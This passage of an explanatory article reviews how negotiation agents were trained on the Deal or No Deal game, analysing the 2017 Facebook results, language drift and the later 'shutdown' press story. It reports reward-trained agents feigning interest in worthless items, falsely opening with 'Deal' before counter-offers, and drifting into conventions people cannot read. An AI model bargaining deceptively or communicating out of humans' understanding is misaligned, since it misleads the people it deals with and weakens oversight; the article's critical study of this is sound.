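# Imitation, reinforcement learning and explicit strategy in end-to-end negotiation agents

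## The bargaining game and the two ways of training an agent to play it

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains with a person or another program over who gets what. Before 2017, programs that did this in ordinary language worked in stages. One component turned the other party's sentence into a symbol, another picked a symbol in reply, and a third turned that symbol into words. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) then built an end-to-end agent, described in *Deal or No Deal?*, in which one neural network reads the dialogue, decides and writes the reply. They trained it first to copy human negotiators and then to win points. The agents trained to win points bargained harder than those trained only to copy, but closed fewer deals with people.

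The researchers also released their game and the human dialogues they collected. Both remain in use. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on six games, including this one. Much of the work in between bears on whether an agent stays closer to what its designers want if they teach it an explicit strategy, or whether it is enough to train it to imitate human turns and then apply reinforcement learning.

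### The rules, and one deal worked through

Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player also sees a private list of what each object is worth to them, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every type has value to at least one player, and at least one type has value to both, so they cannot both score 10.

The players then type whatever they like to each other. When one of them marks that they have a deal, the chat ends and each player separately records who gets what. Only these records determine the score, so an agreement in the chat is not binding. If the records match, each player scores the value of their own objects. If the records differ, even because of a misunderstanding, both score zero. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

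One scenario from the 2017 experiments had three books, three hats and one ball. Each book was worth 2 points to the first player and 1 to the second, each hat was worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and the ball was worth 1 to both.

| First player takes | Second player takes | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 books, 1 hat | 1 book, 2 hats, the ball | 5 | 6 |
| 3 books | 3 hats, the ball | 6 | 7 |
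| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 |

Both players score lower in the top row than in the middle row, although the top row looks like a reasonable compromise. If the first player trades the hat for the second player's book, each gains a point. The resulting deal, in the middle row, is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any change that helps one player hurts the other. Of the 32 ways to divide this pool, eight are Pareto-optimal, including the bottom row. A high share of Pareto-optimal deals shows that players left few points unclaimed, but not that they treated each other fairly.

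### The human dialogues

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The dialogues cover 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of one pool and one pair of private value lists. They average 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. The two players recorded the same deal in 80.1% of the dialogues. The average score was 6.0, and 76.9% of the deals were Pareto-optimal.

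*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) gives two figures to compare with the 6.0. The average over all Pareto-optimal outcomes is 6.6, and the most that two copies of one agent could average against each other is 7.5. Both figures describe completed deals, so an average that counts failures as zeros would be lower partly for that reason. Human performance seems fairly stable. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) had new workers play the game for *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, and 78% of pairs agreed, with the two sides averaging 5.5 and 5.3.

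The language is narrow. The whole collection contains 2,719 distinct words by He and colleagues' count, about a fifth of the vocabulary in the price-haggling dialogues they gathered themselves, and most messages are bare offers. Players do sometimes get angry. In one exchange from the slides *Deal of No Deal?*, by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, a player makes a "final offer", the other demands an even split or no deal, and each tells the other to enjoy walking away with nothing before they settle.

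How the workers were paid matters when training an agent to imitate them. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. A worker who settled for 6 points when 8 were available therefore lost no money, and making a deal quickly probably earned more per hour. Liao and colleagues, who later ran the game with human players against language models, paid 20 cents per point.

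### Imitation

Imitation is supervised training on the human dialogues. The network reads a player's counts and values, then the conversation, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the network to achieve

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g)$$

Here $x_t$ is the word that came next in the human dialogue, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $g$ is the player's private goals, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. Training sets $\theta$ to make the words people typed as probable as possible. Lewis and colleagues use each dialogue twice, once from each player's side. They also train the network to predict the recorded deal.

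The training formula does not include the score, so a worker who gave the hats away for nothing counts as much as one who bargained well. If people in a certain position accept seven times out of ten, a network that fits the data perfectly does too. He et al. object that supervised learning aims to "mimic the average human behavior", and the survey *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2022) repeats the objection. "Average" is a little loose, because the network learns the full range of human behaviour and samples each message from it. But a system that favours its most probable messages is biased towards accepting, whatever the merits of the deal. As Lewis et al. point out, there are fewer ways to agree than to make another offer. The probability of accepting is therefore concentrated on a few wordings, while the probability of making a counter-offer is spread across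 many.

The same probabilities yield the usual measure of how human an agent's language is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 on human text means the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the network's predictions are closer to what people write.

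### Reward optimisation

Reward optimisation starts from the imitation model and changes the target. The agent now plays whole negotiations, and training adjusts it to achieve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim (\theta,\, B)}\big[\,r(x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a complete dialogue between the agent and a partner $B$, $r(x)$ is the number of points the agent won in it, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many such dialogues. After each one, the training procedure compares the score with a running average of earlier scores. Suppose the running average is 5 and the agent has just scored 8. Every word that the agent produced in that dialogue becomes somewhat more probable in its context, the greeting included, with the later words getting the larger push. A score of 2 would have made them all less probable. In Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, a blog post about the work, the company describes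 a division of labour: imitation teaches the mapping between language and meaning, and reward helps to determine which utterance to produce.

The average depends on how the partner $B$ responds, and this tends to cause problems. Practising against people is slow and expensive, so $B$ is usually a frozen copy of the imitation model. In an invented example, one message demands a split worth 9 points and another proposes a split worth 6, which everyone accepts. If the simulated partner gives in to the demand nine times out of ten, demanding earns 8.1 points on average and training will favour it. If real people give in only half the time, the same demand earns 4.5 points on average, less than the modest proposal. He and colleagues observed something close to this: their imitation partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

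Self-play, in which copies of one model practise against each other, is guaranteed in theory to produce optimal play in certain zero-sum games, given enough computing power and a large enough model. Liao and colleagues note that this guarantee does not hold when the task involves collaborating with humans. Deal or No Deal partly involves such collaboration, since two players who don't cooperate at all get nothing.

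### Strategy supervision

A third option, strategy supervision, changes what the network learns to predict. Each human turn comes with a label or text giving the intended move or the reason for it. The table shows three forms of one turn by the player who valued books most in the worked example.

| Form | The turn |
|---|---|
| Words | "If I can have all the books, I can leave you the rest" |
| Dialogue act | propose(me: 3 books; you: 3 hats, 1 ball) |
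| Written reason | Books are worth double to me, and the other player has kept the hats in every offer. To get all the books, I will give up everything else. |

Plain imitation uses only the top row. A dialogue act is a short symbolic label that records the offer without its wording. He et al. produce these labels with simple rules that look for objects, numbers and the words "I" and "you". The written reason in the bottom row is an illustration, because the dataset contains no reasons. A person or another model has to write them afterwards, and nothing ensures that they match what the worker was thinking.

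If $z_t$ is the label or reason for turn $t$ and $x_t$ now stands for the whole message, the training target becomes

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \big[\log p_\theta(z_t \mid \text{history}) + \log p_\theta(x_t \mid z_t,\, \text{history})\big]$$

This is still imitation, but the agent has more to imitate. Designers can inspect the agent's decision and intervene before it becomes a sentence. They can also apply reward only to the choice of $z_t$ and leave the wording untouched.

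Written reasons come in several formats. *PRISMA* (2026) prompts a language model to name the agent's chosen strategy and justify it in a sentence of the form "To …, the agent uses …" before writing the reply. Hua and colleagues train on traces that cover inferring the other side's preferences, choosing an action and anticipating the response. In *AgreeMate*, a student project, Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024) added "thought process" notes to the Deal or No Deal data, hoping to get beyond mimicry. They did not run the same training without the notes, so their results cannot show whether the notes helped. An earlier, smaller model of theirs kept including its strategy in the messages it sent to the other side.

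### Language, conduct and honesty

A comparison of these methods should ask separately whether an agent's language stays human, whether people find the way it bargains acceptable, and whether the agent is honest, because an agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. In one dialogue from the 2017 slides, an agent says "I will take the balls and hat" four times, giving the same answer to every counter-offer. The sentence is good English and deceives nobody, but the human partner asks whether the agent is reading the messages.

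The common measures do not cleanly separate language quality from negotiating behavior. Lewis and colleagues caution that a worse perplexity may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than poorer language. In the study by He and colleagues, people rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner "demonstrated reasonable human behavior", and a low rating could come from either broken grammar or stubbornness. The agreement rate, the share of negotiations in which both sides record the same deal, is closer to a measure of behavior, but it counts both walking away and recording the deal incorrectly as failures.

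Scores need the most care, because researchers average them in two ways:

$$\text{average over all dialogues} = \text{agreement rate} \times \text{average over agreed deals}$$

Against people, the 2017 imitation agent reached a deal 76.5% of the time and averaged 6.2 points per deal, or 4.7 over all dialogues. The agent with reward training averaged 6.4 points per deal but reached a deal only 67.3% of the time, so its average over all dialogues was 4.3. The average over agreed deals leaves out the dialogues that failed because of hard bargaining, which makes an aggressive agent look better than it is. The average over all dialogues is the better guide for someone who uses an agent to bargain for them.

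Honesty has no standard score, but some of what players say can be checked against their recorded private values. Lewis and colleagues describe the human players as generally honest, though the data include exceptions. In the sample dialogue from *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, on the dataset and model sharing platform Hugging Face, a player opens by claiming to love basketball and reading. To that player, the books are worth nothing, each ball is worth 1 point and the single hat is worth 8. A few messages later, the player gives up the books and balls and takes the hat.

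In another dialogue on Hugging Face, one player says hats are worthless and the other says books are. The claim about books, at least, was true, because in the second player's file books are worth 0 points, hats 2 each and balls 3 each. The first player accordingly took both books and one ball, and the second took both hats and the other ball, which gave the second player 7 points. An imitation model trains on these dialogues along with all the others.

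## The 2017 experiments: imitation first, then reward

Lewis and colleagues built four agents from one network. The first only imitates, and the second is the same network after reinforcement learning (RL). The third uses the imitation network but plans when choosing a message, and the fourth does the same with the RL network. All four played against the imitation model and against people, which separates the effects of reward training and planning. Planning helped the agents when they played with people, but reward training did not.

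### The network and its two outputs

Lewis and colleagues show how they prepare the training data using a dialogue in which two people divide three books, two hats and a ball. The first player asked for the books and the hats, the second wanted a book as well as the ball, and the first agreed, which gave them 8 and 4 points. The dialogue appears twice in the data, once from each player's side. In the first player's copy, the input is six whole numbers (3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1), which are the count and value of the books, then the hats, then the ball. The chat follows, with a marker before each message showing whether this player wrote it or read it. Six more numbers record the deal, which gives this player two books, two hats and no ball, and the other player one book, no hats and one ball. The second player's copy has that player's values instead, and the markers are swapped. Neither copy contains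 the other side's values, so the network can only infer them from the chat.

The network is recurrent, which means that it processes the dialogue one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. Its building block is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of the old state to keep at each step. The state $h_t$ and the probability of the next word are

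$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}_w\big(h_{t-1},\,[E x_{t-1},\, h^g]\big), \qquad p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g) \propto \exp(E^\top h_t)$$

Here $E$ is a table with one learned vector for each word, and a smaller GRU summarizes the six input numbers as $h^g$. The network receives this summary again at every word, which helps it learn how the words depend on the player's goals. The network is small, with a state of 128 numbers.

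During training, the network predicts the words of both players. When it negotiates, it samples only its own messages and takes the partner's as input. It can still predict what the partner might write, and the planning method depends on this.

A separate output predicts the deal. Two more GRUs pass over the finished dialogue, one forwards and one backwards, and an attention mechanism gives each word a weight according to how much it matters for the outcome. Six classifiers then predict the six numbers of the deal. Taken one at a time, their best guesses might assign the same hat to both players. The agent therefore lists every division in which each object goes to exactly one player, and picks the division with the highest combined probability:

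$$o^* = \arg\max_{o \in O} \prod_i p_\theta(o_i \mid x,\, g)$$

With three books, two hats and a ball, the set $O$ has 24 members. An agent that bargains well but then records the wrong division scores nothing.

Lewis and colleagues train both outputs together by minimising a joint loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x,g}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{x,g,o}\sum_j \log p_\theta(o_j \mid x,\, g)$$

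The first term is the imitation target with its sign reversed, and the second is the equivalent for the deal. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5. The second term excludes dialogues in which the two people recorded conflicting deals. The researchers also kept 252 scenarios (526 dialogues) out of training to test the agents on new pools and values.

The temperature setting used to generate replies probably made the imitation agent more agreeable than its training data. Lewis and colleagues sample words at a temperature of 0.5, which amounts to squaring each word's probability and rescaling so that the total is 1. In an invented example, suppose people begin a reply with "deal" 30% of the time and with each of ten other words 7% of the time. An agent that had learned these probabilities exactly would begin with "deal" 65% of the time. The size of the effect in the real agent depends on how its probabilities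 were distributed, which the paper does not report. The agent was certainly compliant, though. In the slides for a talk at Stanford, Lewis and colleagues show it answering "I'll take everything" with "Sounds good to me!"

### Practising for points

For the reward stage, Lewis and colleagues made two copies of the imitation model. One copy, $A$, learns. The other, $B$, stays frozen and serves as the simulated partner. They froze it because the messages stopped resembling human language when both copies learned. The two play a complete negotiation, each with its own values, and $A$ receives its score $r$. Each word that $A$ produced then gets a credit:

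$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

$T$ is the length of the dialogue, $\mu$ is the running average of earlier scores, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.95. The update follows REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the network in the direction

$$\sum_{x_t \in X^A} R(x_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g)$$

where $X^A$ is the set of words that $A$ wrote. Subtracting $\mu$ matters because scores are never negative. Without it, even a deal worth 2 points would reinforce the words that led to it.

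The discount weights later words much more heavily than earlier ones. The human dialogues average about 50 words. If $A$ scores 8 in a dialogue of that length when the running average is 5, its last word gets a credit of almost 3, a word 14 places before the end gets about half as much, and the opening word gets about 0.2. Reward training therefore acts mostly on the last few messages, where the agent decides whether to accept, refuse or ask again, and changes the opening offer much more slowly. This would fit with the agents learning mainly to hold out for longer, although nobody tested the connection.

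$A$ practised on 4,086 simulated dialogues. After every four reward updates, Lewis and colleagues made one imitation update on a batch of 16 human examples to keep the language close to English. They made roughly 1,000 imitation updates in total. In their slides, they describe the RL method as "sensitive to hyperparameters", meaning results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

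### Planning with rollouts

Rollouts leave the network's weights alone and change only how the agent picks a message. Before each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It samples 10 candidate messages from the network.
2. For each candidate, it lets the network write the rest of the dialogue, both sides included, five times.
3. It works out the deal at the end of each simulated dialogue and what that deal would be worth.
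4. It sends the candidate with the best average.

In the paper's illustration, the partner has offered the agent one book and wants everything else. One candidate reply accepts, and both simulated endings give the agent the book, worth 1 point. Another candidate reply refuses and demands all three hats. In one simulated ending the partner gives in and the agent scores 9 points, and in the other the partner offers two hats and the agent scores 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points, compared with 1 for accepting, so the agent refuses. The imitation network on its own might well have accepted.

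The full estimate for a candidate message $u$ also takes account of the risk of a mismatch:

$$R(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(o)\; p_\theta(o \mid x,\, g)\,\big]$$

If a simulated dialogue ends in a deal worth 9 points, but the network assigns only a 60% probability to that interpretation of the dialogue, the agent scores the ending at 5.4 points. The agent therefore prefers messages that lead to agreements that are both clear and valuable.

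Two limits of the planner affect the results. All 10 candidate messages come from the network, so a planner built on the imitation model chooses among messages that the model predicts a person would be fairly likely to send. The partner's replies in the simulated endings are also the network's predictions of how a typical person would respond. If real people respond differently to pressure, the planner makes the same kind of mistake as an agent that practised against a compliant partner.

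### Against the imitation model

Each agent first negotiated with the imitation model. The scores count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Agent's score | Partner's score | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| RL | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| RL + rollouts | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

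RL and rollouts raised the agent's score by similar amounts, 1.7 and 1.9 points, but RL lowered the partner's score by 1.3 points and rollouts by only 0.4. Most of RL's gain was therefore a transfer from the partner, whereas rollouts gained mostly by reaching agreement more often and finding better trades, such as giving up an object that the partner valued more.

Harder bargaining did not cost the agents any deals here. The agreement rate rose with each step, and the hardest bargainer had the highest.

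### Against people

Lewis and colleagues then recruited people on Mechanical Turk and told them that their partners were human. Few seemed to realise that they were negotiating with an AI agent. This probably affected how they responded to a stubborn partner, since they thought a person was refusing to compromise.

| Agent | Agent's score, all dialogues | Person's score, all dialogues | Agent's score, agreed deals | Person's score, agreed deals | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
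|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| RL | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| RL + rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The scores are the same in the June 2017 preprint and in the slides for Mike Lewis's Stanford talk on 17 August. The conference version, which Lewis and colleagues published at EMNLP in September, has the same abstract, and its title differs only in using "of" in place of "for".

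The paper's introduction states that agents trained with RL "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". That is true of agreed deals and false over all dialogues. Multiplying the agreement rate by the score on agreed deals shows where the points went:

$$\text{Imitation: } 0.765 \times 6.2 \approx 4.7 \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } 0.673 \times 6.4 \approx 4.3$$

$$\text{Rollouts: } 0.721 \times 7.1 \approx 5.1 \qquad\qquad \text{RL + rollouts: } 0.572 \times 8.0 \approx 4.6$$

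(The third product is slightly below the reported 5.2 because the inputs are rounded.) The RL agent earned 3% more per deal but closed 12% fewer deals. At 6.4 points per deal, it would have needed to reach agreement about 74% of the time to match the imitation agent's overall score.

The combined agent is the more dramatic case. It won 8.0 points per deal, far more than any other agent, and still finished behind the agent that only planned. To match that agent's 5.2 it would have needed an agreement rate of

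$$5.2 / 8.0 = 65\%$$

against its actual 57.2%. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the extra deals would also have been worth 8 points. People had refused those deals on the agent's terms, so the agent would presumably have had to concede something. If the extra deals were worth 5 points each, the agent would have needed an agreement rate of about 70%.

The four agents form a two-by-two comparison of RL and planning. In negotiations with people, adding RL lowered the imitation agent's score by 0.4 points per dialogue and the planning agent's by 0.6. Adding planning raised the score by 0.5 points without RL and 0.3 with it. The agent with the best overall result with people used planning and had trained only on human dialogues.

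RL did improve the agent's margin over its human partner, both with and without rollouts. The slides report this margin over all dialogues as −1.1 for imitation, −0.7 for RL, −0.2 for rollouts and +0.4 for RL with rollouts. Without rollouts, though, the RL agent scored 0.4 points less than the imitation agent, and the gap narrowed because its partner scored 0.8 less. That would be a good result if only winning counted, but the instructions told people to get as many points as they could, and the RL agents trained on their own points, not on the difference.

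When Facebook announced the work by Lewis and colleagues, it said that the performance of the best agent, the combined one, "matched that of human negotiators" and that this agent got better deals about as often as worse ones. A margin of +0.4 is consistent with this. However, 43% of the combined agent's dialogues with people ended with neither side getting anything, compared with about 20% when two people played each other.

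### How much weight the human test can bear

Lewis and colleagues give neither the number of dialogues with people nor a margin of error. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, later retrained the 2017 RL agent and collected nearly 100 conversations between it and people. Its average score over all dialogues was 5.58, with an uncertainty of 0.39. If the 2017 test was of similar size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.4 between two agents. The 2017 scores therefore do not establish whether RL made the agent better or worse at earning points from people. The fall in agreement from 76.5% to 57.2% is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each agent had only 100 dialogues.

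Chawla and colleagues' RL agent did better with people than the original. It averaged 6.96 points on agreed deals, and 19.79% of its negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 32.7% in 2017. However, the new agent practised on nearly 16,000 dialogues, about four times as many as the original. The people also came from a different platform, Prolific, and entered a lottery for a bonus that depended on their performance and effort, so they may have been less willing to forgo points by refusing a deal. Since Chawla and colleagues did not test an imitation agent with people, we cannot tell from their results whether RL improves on imitation.

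Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, ran 1,415 dialogues that paired people with either another person or one of six agents. Three of the agents used a word-by-word network much like the original. Against people, the imitation version scored 5.30, the RL version 6.01 and the version with rollouts 6.99. These scores appear to show a clear advantage for RL over imitation, and a larger one for planning with rollouts.

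Yarats and Lewis do not give agreement rates or explain how they treated failed negotiations, but their scores probably leave out the failures. People playing people averaged 6.64 points. In the original dataset, human pairs agreed 80.1% of the time. If the same was true here and the 6.64 counts failures as zeros, these people must have averaged 8.3 points per completed deal. Liao and colleagues put the highest possible average for two copies of one agent at 7.5, and random pairs of people should not be able to beat that. If the scores do leave out failures, the later test repeats the 2017 finding that RL agents do better in the deals they close, but gives no information about the deals they lose.

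### Repeated demands and false agreement

Lewis and colleagues attribute the missing deals largely to aggressive tactics. The combined agent's dialogues with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitation agent, because it accepted offers less quickly. The agents that pursued reward also tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. This worked on the imitation model, whereas people often preferred to take zero points rather than give in. (Misunderstandings also count as failures, and the paper does not separate the two.)

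Holding out can sometimes benefit the other side too. In one dialogue, the pool was a book, a hat and three balls, and the balls were worth nothing to the combined agent. The agent asked for the book and the hat. The person countered by asking for the book and offering everything else, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. The agent repeated its demand and the person accepted the three balls. The person scored 6 and the agent 10, so both did better than they would have under the person's proposal.

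Cases like this may help explain why the combined agent had both the lowest agreement rate with people and the highest share of Pareto-optimal deals, at 82.4%. When two players want different objects, the partner gives up little by accepting a hard demand, and the two still reach a deal. When they want the same object, the partner is more likely to walk away, and the figures for agreed deals then exclude that dialogue. The 82.4% may therefore partly reflect which negotiations ended in agreement.

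The agent could also make concessions. In one dialogue, a person and the combined agent reached the deal in the middle row of the previous section's worked example, which gives three books to one player and three hats and a ball to the other. The agent first asked for the books and the hats, then offered one book and the ball, and finally accepted the person's proposal. In other dialogues, its apparent concessions were less straightforward because it had begun by feigning interest in objects worthless to it.

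The second fault was opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In an example from the slides, a person offers the agent a book in exchange for the rest. The agent eventually replies "OK, so you get the book and I get the rest", reversing the offer, and the person answers "NO" six times in capitals. The successful dialogue about the three balls contains a milder case, where the agent began its repeated demand with "Ok".

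Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network learns that messages of agreement lead to a close. In the human dialogues, a message that begins with "I agree" usually comes near the end, and the other player rarely goes on bargaining. When the agent simulates the rest of a dialogue after "Deal, so I get three hats", the simulated partner therefore tends to go along with it, and the message gets a high estimated score. In the human data, though, the players' agreement ended the bargaining, and they said "deal" only to confirm it. Real partners noticed that the terms had changed and found the tactic frustrating.

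Lewis and colleagues linked false agreement to both RL and rollouts. In later experiments, Yarats and Lewis found it only in models that used rollouts. But repetition also appeared without planning. An RL agent trained much as in 2017 sent an identical message more than once in 12% of its dialogues, not counting demands that it reworded. The planning agent that did best with people therefore had a behavioral fault that is not reflected in its score.

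### Distance from human text

Lewis and colleagues also measured how far each agent's language had moved from what people write. RL raised perplexity on the held-out human dialogues from 5.47 to 5.86. They also used each agent to rank 2,083 distinct human messages and recorded the position of the one the person had sent. A random order would put that message at about 1,042 on average.

| Agent | Perplexity on human test dialogues | Average rank of the real human message |
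|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.47 | 521.8 |
| RL | 5.86 | 517.6 |
| Rollouts | not reported | 844.1 |
| RL + rollouts | not reported | 859.8 |

The ranks hardly differ between imitation and RL, but they worsen sharply with planning. The agent that planned without RL training drew its candidates from the unaltered imitation network, so its command of English had not changed. It chose different moves from the ones people made, and those moves earned it more points.

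Most messages were fine when read in isolation. About 76% of the imitation agent's messages in self-play were copied from the training data, and the great majority of the rest were fluent. Yarats and Lewis later asked people to rate their partner's language from 1 to 5. The word-by-word imitation agent averaged 3.56, the RL agent 3.52 and the agent with rollouts 3.43, while human partners averaged 3.85.

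## How the language drifted and what kept it human, 2017 to 2021

The reward-trained agent that people bargained with in 2017 wrote ordinary English, but some earlier agents did not. In early runs, Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn from the points they won, and the messages turned into strings of words that no person would type. Researchers call this language drift, and over the next few years several groups found ways to limit it.

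### Two agents learning at once

In a sample from the slides by Lewis and colleagues, one agent writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of Adrienne LaFrance's article for The Atlantic, includes a longer transcript in which the second agent sends nearly the same message six times. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal.

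It is hard to tell whether the repetitions meant anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that agents could use repetition to count, so that saying "the" five times might be a request for five copies of an object. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interprets "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three objects, with the rest going to the partner. That fits the three "i"s after "can" but not the two before it. Kahn also calls the private language the most efficient way for two bots to negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with the rows of full stops. Neither the paper nor the slides report how often these agents reached a deal, or whether changing the number of repetitions changed what the partner did. Without such a test, the repetitions could be either a code or noise that the partner had learned to ignore.

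Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought it reasonable to call the agents' output a "language" in the loose sense of "machine language". In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he doubted that it had the word, phrase and sentence structure of a human language. He also offered to bet that nothing descended from it would exist in ten years.

### Why the wording drifted

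Reward training adjusts the probability of every word the agent wrote according to the points it scored, so a stray second "to me" becomes more or less likely even if it had no effect on the result. Over many games, these adjustments to irrelevant words roughly cancel out, but the small differences accumulate, and nothing in the score rewards a return to English. Batra explained the drift by saying, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

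A frozen partner indirectly discourages garbled messages. Because it learned to read from human dialogues, a garbled message is likely to draw a useless reply or lead to mismatched records, which score zero. A partner that is also learning can instead adapt to the garbled messages. In principle, two agents could swap the words "book" and "hat" in everything they write and read, and win exactly as many points as before. The training target doesn't reward English itself, which is only the language both agents start with.

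The agent in the published results, which had a frozen partner and regular imitation updates, changed much less. Its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which means that the typical probability it gave to the next word of a human message fell only from about 18.3% to 17.1%. Perplexity does not measure the quality of the agent's own messages, but people's ratings of a similar agent also suggest a mild change.

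### The "shutdown" story of summer 2017

The press story grew out of one sentence in a Facebook post of 14 June 2017. The post explained that the researchers had frozen the partner agent because updating both agents led them away from human language, as they "developed their own language for negotiating". The paper by Lewis and colleagues explains the same decision but mentions only the divergence from human language.

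According to TheWrap's *Facebook Project's Artificial Intelligence Rivals Human Dealmakers*, the researchers "had to pause the experiment". In mid-July, Fast Co. Design published a longer and fairly sober account that included Batra's remark about the missing reward. By 31 July, other outlets were reporting an emergency. Quartz quotes one headline as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reports that the Mirror, the Independent and the Telegraph ran similar stories, all based on the June post.

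The BBC and others corrected the story within days. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) identified the central error, which was to report that Facebook had shut the program down when the researchers had only reprogrammed it. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and irresponsible in a post. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), he wrote that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward, and that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as unplugging an AI.

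Mike Lewis told the fact-checking website Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He confirmed that the team had stopped some experiments because the agents were not using English words as people do, and the team wanted bots that could communicate with people. The researchers changed the training and carried on. They had done all this before the paper came out in June, more than six weeks before the headlines.

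The story resurfaced in February 2026, when journalists reported that AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, were asking for private channels. Batra told Kahn it felt like seeing the "same movie play out over and over again", with people attributing intentions to things that have mechanistic explanations.

### Drift in grammar, meaning and use

Drift is hard to measure in bargaining because there is no exact standard for which words an agent should have used. Later researchers mostly turned to translation and reference games. In these games both agents succeed or fail together, so the results show how training affects language but not how it affects bargaining.

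The translation game comes from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One agent, the sender, translates a French picture caption into English, and another, the receiver, translates that English into German. The sender's reward is the log-probability that the receiver assigns to the correct German caption. Both agents keep learning, and the reward does not depend on whether the English is good. But people had also written English captions for the same pictures, so Lee and colleagues could compare the sender's English with those captions.

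The reference game comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020). A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the right scene from the description. The speaker's reward is 1 if the listener picks correctly and −1 otherwise.

These games produced different kinds of drift, of which drift in grammar is the easiest to spot. One of Lee and colleagues' agents described an old man looking at a table in a message that ended with the word "table" six times. The sender had no incentive to end its messages, so it tended to repeat a word until it reached the length limit. The rows of full stops in the Facebook transcript may have a similar cause.

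Words can also change meaning. Another agent wrote "punk" where the human caption had "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although nothing in its training data linked the two words. In Lee and colleagues' examples, the receiver correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for child. A grammar check would not catch this substitution in an otherwise fluent sentence.

Drift in how agents use language, which Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift, is subtler still. In one of their tests the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was good English but true of both the target scene and the other scene, so a person could only guess which scene the speaker meant. The listener that had trained with the speaker still picked the right one, because the two had developed their own convention, which people did not share, about when to use the sentence.

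In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) use the term functional drift for another case, in which an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another. The 2017 agents that wrote "Deal" before a counter-offer did something similar, though mainly because of the planner rather than language drift.

### Adding a language score to the reward

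The most direct remedy is to reward English itself. Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on ordinary English text and had it score every message that the sender wrote. The sender's reward became

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta \log p_{LM}(\text{English})$$

Here $p_B$ is the receiver's probability for the correct German, $p_{LM}$ is the language model's probability for the English message, and $\beta$ sets how much the language score counts. Another version added a score for how well the message matched the picture, using a model trained to pair captions with images.

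BLEU scores translation quality from 0 to 100 by comparing the words and short phrases in a translation with those in a human one. The French-to-English score measures how far the messages drifted, and the French-to-German score measures how well the pair did its task.

| Training of the sender | French to English | French to German, through English |
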